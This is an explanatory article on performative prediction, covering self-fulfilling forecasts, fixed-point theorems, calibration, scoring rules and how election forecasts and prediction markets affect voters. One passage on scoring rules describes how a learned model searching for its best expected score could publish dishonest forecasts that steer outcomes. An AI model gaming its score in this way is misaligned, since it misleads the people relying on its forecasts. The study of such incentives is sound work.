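# Learned models in markets, elections and other settings where people respond to the prediction

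## Why predicting people differs from predicting physical systems

A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome or data it is about. An election forecast may change who votes, and a bank that charges a customer a higher interest rate because it expects a default makes that default more likely. Economists and sociologists argued about such forecasts from the 1920s onwards. Computer scientists began studying the problem in earnest around 2020, when learned models (programs that infer a rule from past examples) were already ranking videos and estimating credit risk. They worried that these models rely on past data, which can stop being a good guide once people respond to the model.

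### The fixed source of data

Supervised learning, the standard way of building such models, starts from pairs of features x (for example, what a lender knows about an applicant) and outcomes y (whether the applicant repaid). It treats every pair z = (x, y), past or future, as a draw from the same probability distribution D. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model with parameters θ is about z. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over D.

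D does not depend on θ, so the theory assumes that the same people will apply and repay at the same rates whichever model the bank picks. This is the fixed-distribution assumption. Probably nobody believes it holds exactly, and practitioners call its failure distribution shift, a general term for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. The term does not distinguish between causes, even though the causes matter.

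Merton (1948) pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. A machine bearing wears, so vibration readings from its first year are a poor guide to its fifth, but it would wear in the same way if nobody were modelling it. A traffic forecast, however, can change the traffic it predicts. In an example from *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), a service announces that a road is quiet, and drivers switch to it and fill it. Similarly, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail.

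Prediction targets can change in three ways that are easily confused. A bearing changes regardless of the prediction, and newer data usually corrects for this. Traffic responds to the forecast, but drivers only want to get home and don't care whether the forecast is accurate. Some people also work against the model. A spammer who learns what a filter blocks will rewrite the message until it gets through. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the computer-science literature on the subject, treats this kind of strategic behaviour as a special case of response. That is mathematically correct, but the distinction is still useful because the spammer keeps searching for whatever the filter misses.

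All three can appear as the same drop in accuracy in a log of prediction errors. Telling them apart requires asking what the data would have been if a different model, or none, had been used.

Predictions can also change what happens in physical systems when people act on them. Suppose a model predicts that a bearing will fail, and a maintenance crew replaces it. The failure never happens, and the record shows a healthy machine where the model predicted a broken one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the larger example of climate forecasts that shape policy and, through it, the later weather.

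### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

In a 1928 book, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, gave several arguments for pessimism about economic forecasting. One was that economic samples were too small and too mixed to support statistical induction, as the blog post *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020) recounts. Better data might resolve that problem, but no amount of data would resolve another he raised. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), a history of early economic forecasters, quotes him as holding that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

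Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover after all, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem gets worse with more than two people.

It is hard to dispute that people act on forecasts they trust, but it does not follow that their actions must make those forecasts wrong. The Holmes story obscures this because its two characters have opposed aims: Moriarty succeeds by matching Holmes's choice, and Holmes by avoiding a match. Depositors who hear a rumour that their bank will fail, by contrast, all want to get their money out, and their withdrawals push the outcome towards the prediction.

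The American sociologist Robert Merton took up this case twenty years later. In his parable, the Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour that it is insolvent leads so many depositors to withdraw their money that it becomes insolvent. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. (In a footnote he mentioned the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-negating prediction.) His main concern was racial discrimination. White union members excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with few jobs to take except strikebreaking. As evidence that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted Black members.

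For anyone running a learned model, self-fulfilling forecasts are arguably more troubling than self-negating ones, because self-negating forecasts at least produce visible errors. Merton observed that when a prophecy fulfills itself, the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a stricter definition that is easier to test. Somebody believes that a thing has some property and acts on the belief, and the action gives the thing that property. The people involved also mistake what happened for an ordinary correct judgement. Testing for such a prophecy means asking whether a different belief would have led to a different result. A teacher who expects much of a pupil may teach that pupil better, or may simply have spotted talent, and good marks at the end of the year are consistent with both. Researchers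 have tried to separate the two by telling teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had unusual promise. But Biggs suspects that once the first results had appeared in the press, teachers in later studies no longer believed the psychologists.

In a 1954 paper, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal effect, from public ones, which can change events. The later theory relies on this distinction. If p is the published forecast and the response function R gives the outcome that follows its publication, the forecast comes true when p = R(p). Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in the same year, used a fixed-point theorem to show that such a p exists under fairly mild conditions, so Morgenstern's claim of impossibility was too strong.

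When an analyst tests a model on old data, its predictions are private, so they could not have affected what people did. Once a firm deploys the model, its predictions become public and people can respond to them. The old score does not measure how well the model predicts in that situation.

### The distribution map and performative risk

Perdomo and colleagues carried the idea over to machine learning with one change of notation. In place of D they write D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The rule that assigns a distribution to each model is the distribution map. The average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces is its performative risk:

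PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Changing the model's parameters θ changes both its predictions and the data they are tested against. The person choosing the model generally does not know how the data would be distributed, D(θ), under a model that has not yet been used.

"Performative Prediction" gives a simple example of the effect. Cases come in two kinds, x = +1 and x = −1. The model's score is ½ + θx, and the true chance that y = 1 is ½ + μx + εθx, where ε sets how strongly the score affects the outcome. Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 (values chosen here for convenience), and everybody starts with a score of one half, so θ = 0. The outcome then occurs in 70% of the +1 cases and 30% of the others. Training on these data gives θ = 0.2, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3, which match the frequencies exactly. Deploying that model moves the frequencies to 72% and 28%. The scores are now slightly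 off, but the average squared error has fallen from 0.21 to 0.202, because the model pushed the two groups further apart and so made their outcomes easier to predict. A falling loss after deployment is therefore weak evidence that the model represents its subject any better.

The distribution map D is broader than the response function R of the 1950s. R takes one number, such as a price forecast, and returns one number, while D takes a whole model and returns a population of cases, including their features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also stress that in the older economics a single central forecast moved the aggregate, whereas with D many individual predictions each move one person and so shift the aggregate.

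### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is one of two measures of probability forecasts that recur in this literature. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases it gives probability v, the event happens a fraction v of the time. For example, a weather service that announces a 70% chance of rain on ten days is calibrated on those days if it rains on seven of them.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the same ten days, the seven wet days scored 0.09 each and the three dry days 0.49 each, for an average of 0.21. Forecasting 50% every day would have scored 0.25, and a perfect forecaster 0. Calibration alone is a fairly weak requirement. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a service that forecasts 30% every morning is calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish wet days from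 dry ones.

When the forecast affects the outcome, calibration and the Brier score become harder to interpret. In an extreme case, depositors might be so suggestible that whatever failure probability a regulator publishes for the country's banks, that share of the banks fails. If the regulator publishes 50%, half of them fail, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated with a Brier score of 0.25. If it publishes 1%, one in a hundred fails, and the forecast is still perfectly calibrated, but the score is about 0.01. The regulator needs no knowledge of banking to get either result. Perdomo proves a general result of this type. Forecasts can be calibrated within every subgroup one might check and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, and they can even have the highest performative risk of the models compared.

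### Four channels

Predictions affect the data in four main ways. Most simply, people read a published forecast and change their plans, as drivers and depositors do. Institutions also act on predictions, as when a lender sets an interest rate or a police force sends patrols where a model predicts crime, and the people affected may never see the prediction. People can also change the features a model uses in order to get a better result. Finally, traders who believe a price forecast buy or sell on it, which moves the price.

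*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) goes further, arguing that performativity is the fundamental condition of all applied machine learning. It borrows a scale from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that runs from models that people only use, through models that change behaviour, to models that make the world resemble them. The paper places every deployed system at the middle grade or above. The maintenance crew example gives this some support, but the size of the effect has to be measured, and in a given application ε may be close enough to zero that the ordinary theory works well.

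### The comparison with physics and engineering

Feedback alone does not set social prediction apart, because some physical systems have it too. A thermostat heats a room and then measures the temperature it has changed, and engineers have had a good theory of such devices since the 1940s. In *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, Beinhocker (2013) gives two further requirements for a system to be "reflexive", a word for two-way influence between observers and what they observe. The agents must revise their internal models as they go, and their surroundings must be complex, with many different agents and nonlinear feedback.

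Neither addition requires people. Several thermostats with different targets in one room may settle down or oscillate, and with a nonlinear rule the temperature can swing chaotically. Beinhocker counts a bacterium swimming towards sugar as a reflexive system and concludes that social and physical science differ in degree. He also distinguishes forecasting a particular future state from testing what a theory implies. Evolutionary biology does badly at forecasting but well at testing, and he sees no reason why economics should not do the same.

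The investor George Soros describes a loop in which traders form beliefs from prices and fundamentals, then alter both by acting on those beliefs (Park, 2026, *Reflexivity as Prompt*). For instance, a rising share price makes it cheaper for a firm to raise capital. Soros concluded that the methods of natural science cannot explain or predict such processes. Huber and Sornette (2016) disagree in *Can there be a physics of financial markets?*, arguing that econophysics, which applies the tools of statistical physics to markets, can already account for reflexivity scientifically. They add that a science of markets will also need other disciplines.

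Their best evidence is probably an earlier measurement. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks to about 24 million price changes, from 1998 to 2010, in a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index. In the model, some price changes come from outside at a background rate, and each change triggers n others on average. If n is below 1, an outside change has an average of n + n² + … = n/(1 − n) descendants, so n is the share of all changes triggered by earlier ones. They estimated that the share due to outside information, 1 − n, fell from 70% in 1998 to less than 30% from 2007 onwards.

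This counts against the strong form of Soros's claim, since a tool from physics revealed a measurable regularity in a reflexive system, but it does little to solve the problem of prediction. The model uses only the times of price changes, not news, so "outside information" means whatever the echoes don't explain. Some of the echo is mechanical, because a trader who splits a large order also produces a cluster of price changes. And n describes how price changes follow earlier ones. It doesn't estimate what traders would do if someone published a particular forecast, which the distribution map requires. In his lecture slides, *The Physics of Finance?*, Huber (2016) himself warns against generalising too far from simplified analogies between physical and financial systems.

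Predicting people differs from predicting physical systems less than Morgenstern or Soros supposed. The remaining difference is that we usually don't know in advance how people will respond to a prediction. An engineer can run a motor through its whole range on a test bench before connecting it to anything, but a bank cannot charge the same applicant two interest rates and see which one leads to default.

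People also change how they respond to predictions as they learn, whereas a boiler does not learn from its thermostat. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. That assumption fails when drivers who have been stuck in traffic a few times on a road announced as quiet start to discount the announcement, even though the model has not changed.

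Finally, people may choose their response to defeat the model. A fraudster who finds a gap in a screening model will exploit it and will probably tell others. Engineers also design for the worst case, and an aircraft has to survive gusts stronger than any it is likely to meet, but those gusts do not depend on what the designer left out.

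## When a published forecast can still come true

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Simon's paper on election forecasts both use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to answer Morgenstern. The theorem can handle forecasts of several quantities at once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the intermediate value theorem from calculus is enough for a single number.

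### The theorem of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon

Suppose the forecast p and the resulting outcome R(p) both lie between 0 and 1. (For a yes-or-no event, R(p) is the probability of the event.) Assume R is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Then at least one forecast satisfies p = R(p).

The proof uses the gap h(p) = R(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap equals R(0), which cannot be negative, and at p = 1 it equals R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Since h is continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who publishes that p will be right.

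Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend, and a higher figure makes more drivers fill up early. If it publishes p, the actual probability becomes R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0 is too low, because it leads to a probability of 0.2, and a forecast of 1 is too high, because it leads to 0.7. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives 0.4, the one forecast that matches the probability it produces. A newspaper that doesn't know R could approach 0.4 by repeatedly publishing the frequency it last observed. If it publishes 0.2 for a while, the stations will run dry on about 30% of weekends. Publishing 0.3 then leads to about 35%, and the distance from 0.4 roughly halves each time.

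Many social quantities cannot vary continuously. A vote share, for example, moves in steps because votes are whole numbers. This matters little in a large electorate, because if no jump in R exceeds some small size, at least one forecast will miss by no more than that size.

### Several correct forecasts, or none

The theorem leaves room for more than one correct forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, whose readers take the forecast into account when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The response is

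R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct once the newspaper publishes it. If it prints 10%, the bank will probably survive, and if it prints 90%, the bank will probably suffer a run. By choosing between these two accurate forecasts, the newspaper also chooses what is likely to happen to the bank. The 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper printed 70% instead, the true probability would be 71.8%, and repeated corrections would raise the forecast to 90%.

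Several fixed points can exist only if a higher forecast raises the outcome over some range. If a higher forecast always lowers the outcome, as with traffic, and the reaction is continuous, then R(p) − p falls steadily and crosses zero once. The self-defeating forecasts that Morgenstern had in mind are therefore the simpler case.

If R is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose an event happens exactly when the published probability p is below 0.5. Then R(p) is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so it never equals p. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar, stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works, so a high forecast prevents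 the infections and a low one lets them happen.

Real institutions use cut-offs too. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. A crowd of people with different thresholds responds more smoothly than one official with a single threshold, so continuity is probably a better assumption for drivers than for governments.

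### Calibration by randomising

Perdomo showed that a forecaster can be calibrated by randomising, even when there is no fixed point. For example, if an event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, the forecaster can toss a coin each day and announce 0.49 on heads and 0.51 on tails. The event then happens on about half the days, and the average forecast is about 0.5, so the forecasts are calibrated when rounded to the nearest ten per cent.

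His general result covers any response to the forecast, continuous or not. A person with features x is drawn from a fixed population, the forecaster announces p, and the outcome y may depend in any way on x and p. Calibration here means passing a set of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p), and the forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero. The constant test c = 1 compares the average forecast with the average outcome, and the 1954 theorem guaranteed only that these two match. A test that equals 1 for women over sixty and 0 for everyone else checks the forecasts for that group.

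The proof converts this into a game of many rounds against an opponent, which looks like a harder problem. In each round the forecaster commits to a rule that gives a forecast for every possible x. The opponent, who knows the rule, then picks the person and the outcome. This game is known as online calibration, and researchers have had algorithms for it since the mid-2000s. These algorithms keep the total error on each test growing more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.

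Perdomo illustrates the result with an algorithm called K29. For each possible forecast p, K29 adds up its past errors, giving more weight to cases that resemble the current one and to forecasts close to p. A positive total means that forecasts in similar cases were too low. If the total is still positive at p = 1, the algorithm forecasts 1, and if it is negative even at p = 0, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it searches for a p at which the total is zero, which must exist because the total is continuous in p. With this choice, no outcome can push the accumulated error further in the direction it already leans, and after T rounds the error has grown only in proportion to √T. The 1954 proof used the same intermediate value argument, but here it applies to a function that the forecaster designed, so the public's response need not be continuous.

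The last step replaces the opponent with the real public, which cannot be harder to deal with than an opponent free to choose any outcome. The forecaster runs the algorithm for n rounds, publishing forecasts and recording what happens, and keeps all n rules it used. For each new person, the forecaster picks one of these rules at random and announces the forecast it gives. The average error on each test then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in ordinary statistics.

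The K29 guarantee covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast p. It must exclude tests that jump at 0.5, because such a test could show that the event always followed a forecast of 0.49 and never followed one of 0.51. A steep but continuous test could also detect this pattern, but the forecaster can evade it by moving the two forecasts closer together. The forecasts are therefore calibrated only for observers who cannot tell nearly equal forecasts apart. The result also assumes that people keep responding to the announced number in the same way, which seems doubtful once they notice that the event never follows a forecast of 0.51.

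Perdomo's example of calibrated forecasts that explain none of the variation in outcomes has no features. A forecast of p makes the probability of the event p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5 and p − 0.01 if p is higher, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it can pass every continuous test as closely as one wants. Yet these forecasts amount to announcing 50% every time, and their average squared error is about 0.25, within 0.0001 of the worst that any forecast could get.

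As with the suggestible depositors, an extreme forecast would have scored far better. Announcing 0 would have made the event happen in 1% of cases and announcing 1 in 99%, so either forecast would have had an average squared error of 0.01. If the event is a bank failure, the two forecasts get the same score despite having opposite effects on whether the bank fails. The example assumes that the public believes almost any forecast. When people respond more weakly, a forecaster loses less accuracy by staying calibrated.

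### Why the best score stops going to the honest forecast

An employer who pays forecasters by their scores wants the scores to reward honest forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper as long as the forecast doesn't influence the event. If the event has a fixed probability q, the expected loss from forecasting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures the forecast's inaccuracy, and the second measures the event's uncertainty. The forecaster can change only the first term, so p = q gives the lowest expected loss.

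When the forecast influences the outcome, q becomes R(p), so the forecaster can also change the uncertainty. In the petrol example, where R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the two parts add up to 0.2 + 0.1p.

| Forecast p | Resulting probability R(p) | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
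| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Announcing 0 gets the best score, even though the stations then have a 20% chance of running dry. Compared with the honest forecast of 0.4, it adds 0.04 of inaccuracy but removes 0.08 of uncertainty.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that other scoring rules have the same problem. A rule is strictly proper if every misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score when the forecast has no influence. For any such rule and any number strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response whose only fixed point is that number, but under which a different forecast scores better. The response can even be damped, meaning that the outcome moves by less than the forecast. They also show that, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast for a randomly chosen smooth response is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

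Under the Brier score, inaccuracy is zero at a fixed point, and a misreport of size d raises it only in proportion to d². The same misreport usually changes the uncertainty in proportion to d, so a small enough misreport in the direction that lowers uncertainty improves the expected score. The exceptions are when the response is flat at the fixed point and when the fixed point is exactly 0.5, where uncertainty peaks.

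They also showed that, under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast misses the resulting probability by at most the steepest slope of R times the forecast's distance from 0.5. For the petrol stations, the bound is 0.25 and the actual miss is 0.2. They then simulated 948 randomly generated linear responses with five possible outcomes. The distance between the announced and actual probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, averaged 0.10. Real responses may look quite different, so this average is weak evidence about the errors to expect in practice.

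It is less clear when a learned model would exploit this. Fitting a model to old data gives it no incentive to do so, because its parameters cannot change the old outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways it could happen anyway. A system might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between firms could also favour the models that score best in use, and therefore steering, even if nobody intended it.

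### Remedies

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no event with a known limit on the slope of the response R, some scoring rule keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one wants. But such a rule must punish errors at some probabilities far more than at others, and the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They call it unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response with a given limit on its slope. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, earlier found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive in a model with audits, though only for yes-or-no events and particular forms of response.

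Another option is to make the forecaster treat the outcome as given. The forecaster publishes the best forecast for the frequencies seen last time, observes the new frequencies and repeats, as the newspaper did on its way to 0.4. If the forecasts settle, they settle at a fixed point. Where there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one is reached, and the forecaster's score has no effect on this. Oesterheld and colleagues find that a prediction market in which every trader is small also ends up close to a fixed point.

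A forecaster can also predict the outcome under each possible action. In the pandemic example, no single probability is correct, but it is correct to forecast many infections without distancing and few with it. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditioned on, and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. This approach may suit a ministry with two options. It is much harder to use for an inflation forecast with millions of readers, because nobody can list all the ways they might react.

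Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to mislead, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome. Hudson and Boeken and colleagues both use an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to a firm choosing between two launch plans. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25, and the firm picks the plan with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the firm picks plan A and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the firm picks plan B and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The firm ends up with the worse plan, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the firm always picks the plan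 that looks best.

Hudson avoids this problem by using at least two forecasters and paying each one's score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster who steers the firm towards the more predictable plan then improves everyone's score equally and gains nothing. The firm also judges each plan by the most favourable forecast it receives. If one forecaster reports 0.2 for plan A and the other honestly reports 0.5, the firm still chooses A, and the first forecaster has an expected loss of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the other. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the firm takes the plan it would prefer if it knew the truth. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters do not.

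Boeken and colleagues deal with the uncertainty term directly, by estimating it and subtracting it from the loss. In the petrol example the honest forecast of 0.4 would then score 0, and announcing 0 would score 0.04. If the event happened in a fraction m of n cases under the same forecast p, the estimated inaccuracy is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1),

which is right on average for any n of at least 2. The method needs several outcomes under the same forecast, so it could work for weekly petrol forecasts but not for a single election. It also gives every fixed point a perfect score, so the newspaper that forecasts a bank run would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. An employer who can put a value on each outcome could pay forecasters for good outcomes instead, with a small bonus for accuracy, and Boeken and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind works if the options differ enough in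 value.

### What remains of Morgenstern's objection

The 1954 theorem answers Morgenstern only where the response is continuous, and it is unclear how often economies meet that condition. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work in a model of an economy trading under uncertainty. Jordan found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Randomising the forecast solves this problem mathematically, but a central bank that chose its inflation forecast at random would probably lose its readers' trust.

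The 1954 proof does not help anyone find the forecast either. A forecaster who knew R could solve for p, but R includes people's reactions to forecasts that nobody has published. Perdomo's method learns from published forecasts and their outcomes, but it needs many of them. With ten tests and 95% confidence, his bound guarantees an average error of at most about 0.12 on each test after 10,000 forecasts, and about 0.012 after a million. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm may do better. A large lender might collect that many cases before its customers' behaviour changes much, but a forecaster of national recessions cannot. Morgenstern's other complaint, that economic samples are too small, therefore still applies.

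The theorems also don't show that a correct forecast is worth publishing. A newspaper that prints an accurate 90% forecast of a bank run helps to ruin the bank. If it knows R well enough to find that forecast, it could also have found the accurate 10% forecast. Choosing between them requires a judgment about which outcome is better, and neither calibration nor the Brier score measures that.

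## Election forecasts, betting odds and voters

Election forecasters are often unsure whether a forecast will help or hurt the leading candidate, whereas a newspaper that prints a high chance of a bank run can guess how its readers will react. A report that a candidate is well ahead may persuade undecided voters to join the winning side, or it may persuade the candidate's own supporters that they don't need to vote.

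A poll gives each candidate's share of support, while a statistical model or a betting market gives each candidate's chance of winning. In July 2026, a poll of the Senate race in Maine had the Democrat ahead by 49% to 46%, while bettors on Polymarket put the Democrats' chance of winning at 68%, according to Tufts Now (2026). Polymarket and its rival Kalshi run prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a candidate wins. Journalists usually report a price of 68 cents as a 68% chance. By November 2026, CBS, CNN, Fox and other news companies had partnered with these firms, according to The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test*.

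### Routes from a forecast to a result

Suppose a forecaster announces that candidate A will probably beat candidate B. The table lists the main ways people might react. A reaction makes the forecast "truer" if it raises A's chance of winning and "falser" if it lowers that chance.

| Who reacts | Reaction | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters | Stay at home because the race looks safe | Falser |
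| B's supporters | Stay at home because the race looks lost | Truer |
| Undecided voters | Join the likely winner (bandwagon effect) | Truer |
| Undecided voters | Rally to the candidate who is behind (underdog effect) | Falser |
| Donors | Stop giving to B | Truer |
| Journalists | Treat B as a hopeless candidate | Truer |
| A's party | Moves money from A to closer races | Falser |
| B's party | Moves money from B to closer races | Truer |

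Several of these reactions can happen at once and cancel each other out. Their effect also depends on how close the race is. A shift of half a point can decide a tied race, but not one where a candidate leads by twenty points. If the forecast shows a close race, both parties may send money, and the party that spends it better benefits.

### Experiments on beliefs and willingness to vote

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested whether the format of a forecast matters. They showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a projection for an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared the respondent's views. Some people saw A's projected share of the vote, some saw A's chance of winning, and some saw both. Both numbers summarised the same simulated polls, so a 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

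People who saw only the probability were on average 7 points more certain who would win, on a scale of 0 to 100, and expected a bigger victory. Those who read that candidate A would get 55% of the vote expected A to get 56.5%, while those who read that A had an 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%. About 9% of the people who saw only a probability repeated it as the vote share. *How accurately did polling, Polymarket data predict 2026 election results?* (Jaime, 2026) makes the reverse mistake, describing a Georgia candidate's 52% in the polls as a 52% chance of winning.

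About 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever projection they saw, but saying so in a survey takes no effort. Westwood and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which voting cost money. They gave each of 1,171 people $15 and assigned them to a team in each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and, according to the instructions, raised the team's chance of winning. Members of the winning team gained $2 and members of the losing team lost $2. Before deciding, players saw a randomly chosen vote share and win probability for their team.

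When the win probability was 20 points away from 50%, voting fell by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). The vote share had no detectable effect, but it may still have had one. Its estimated effect per point was 0.13, fairly close to the 0.17 for win probability, and was hard to measure precisely because the vote shares ranged only from 40% to 60%.

Players on teams that were behind reacted about as strongly as players on teams that were ahead. If real voters did the same, turnout would fall on both sides and the result would hardly change. Suppose 52% of a state's electorate prefers A, 48% prefers B, and 60% of each group would normally vote. If a forecast cuts turnout by 3.4 points in both groups, A still gets 52% of the vote. If it cuts turnout only among A's supporters, A's share drops to about 50.5%.

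Westwood and colleagues suspected that something like this one-sided case happened in 2016. The websites that published win probabilities had left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected Hillary Clinton to win comfortably. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points and would have closed the gap with less than one extra vote for every 200 she received. But this shows only that a small effect could have mattered. The game left out party loyalty and habit, which bring many people to the polls whatever the forecast.

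The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, financed a more recent experiment with betting odds and published the results on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections. According to Dagens PS's *Studie*, a Swedish newspaper report on the experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans who said they were registered voters judged invented candidates for Congress. They picked a candidate with odds of 67% on the prediction market Kalshi as the likely winner 10 percentage points more often than one with odds of 50%, and 20 points more often when the odds were 84%. Only 19% of them thought prediction markets were accurate, compared with 37% for ordinary polls. Warning them about the markets did not change how much they relied on the odds.

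Odds can therefore influence people who say they distrust them. The effect was not very large in the experiment. Somebody who trusted the odds completely would pick the 67% candidate every time, so a difference of 10 points suggests that most respondents gave the odds little weight. The effect may be even smaller in a real race, where voters also have polls, party labels and local news. The experiment measured only beliefs about who would win, so it did not test the suggestion in Dagens PS that odds could sway votes.

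### Field evidence on turnout and vote choice

The largest effect in real elections comes from France, where people in some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had come out. Morton and colleagues used a reform of the voting rules to estimate the effect. According to Westwood and colleagues, they found that turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the exit polls. Exit polls nearly reveal the winner, so this is probably an upper limit on the effect of a forecast published weeks earlier.

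Researchers who tried to change beliefs before election day have mostly found much less. In Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*, Andy Hall, who studies elections and prediction markets, describes a Massachusetts legislative race that ended in a tie and had to be run again. Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler told a random group of voters that the previous election had come down to a single vote, and this barely moved turnout. Gerber and colleagues showed people different poll results in large field experiments. People changed their minds about how close the race was, but few of them changed their minds about voting. Hall also cites a study of Swiss referendums in which heavily publicised close polls raised turnout by a few points. (He discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi.)

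One experiment that Westwood and colleagues cite found a larger effect among people who heard by telephone that a race was close. Postcards with the same kind of message had no effect, perhaps because people threw them away. None of these experiments changed the forecast for a whole electorate, so they would miss any effect that works through campaigns or the press. Most also used messages saying that a race was close, whereas the worry about win probabilities is that they make a race look decided.

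There is less evidence on vote choice. Hall argues that American elections are fairly stable, and that results would look far more chaotic if voters were quick to follow whoever was ahead. This counts against a strong bandwagon effect in general elections, though bandwagon and underdog effects could both exist and roughly cancel out. It is also weak evidence about primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party and voters have less to guide them.

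### Donors, campaigns and a fake poll

Many studies have confirmed that closer elections have higher turnout. But campaigns also spend more in competitive districts, as Westwood and colleagues point out, so the pattern may owe more to advertising and canvassing than to voters' beliefs about the race. A party could use a forecast to identify competitive districts and spend more there, which could change the result even if no voter had seen the forecast.

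An unusual case from Michigan suggests how quickly a candidate who seems to be behind can lose support. In June 2026, Wedgewood Polls released a poll of the Democratic Senate primary that showed Mallory McMorrow behind both of her opponents. The firm later admitted that it had made the numbers up. Spencer's *Prediction markets offered another way to forecast NC's elections* reports that McMorrow suspended her campaign less than a week after the poll came out and said it had contributed to a loss of support and momentum.

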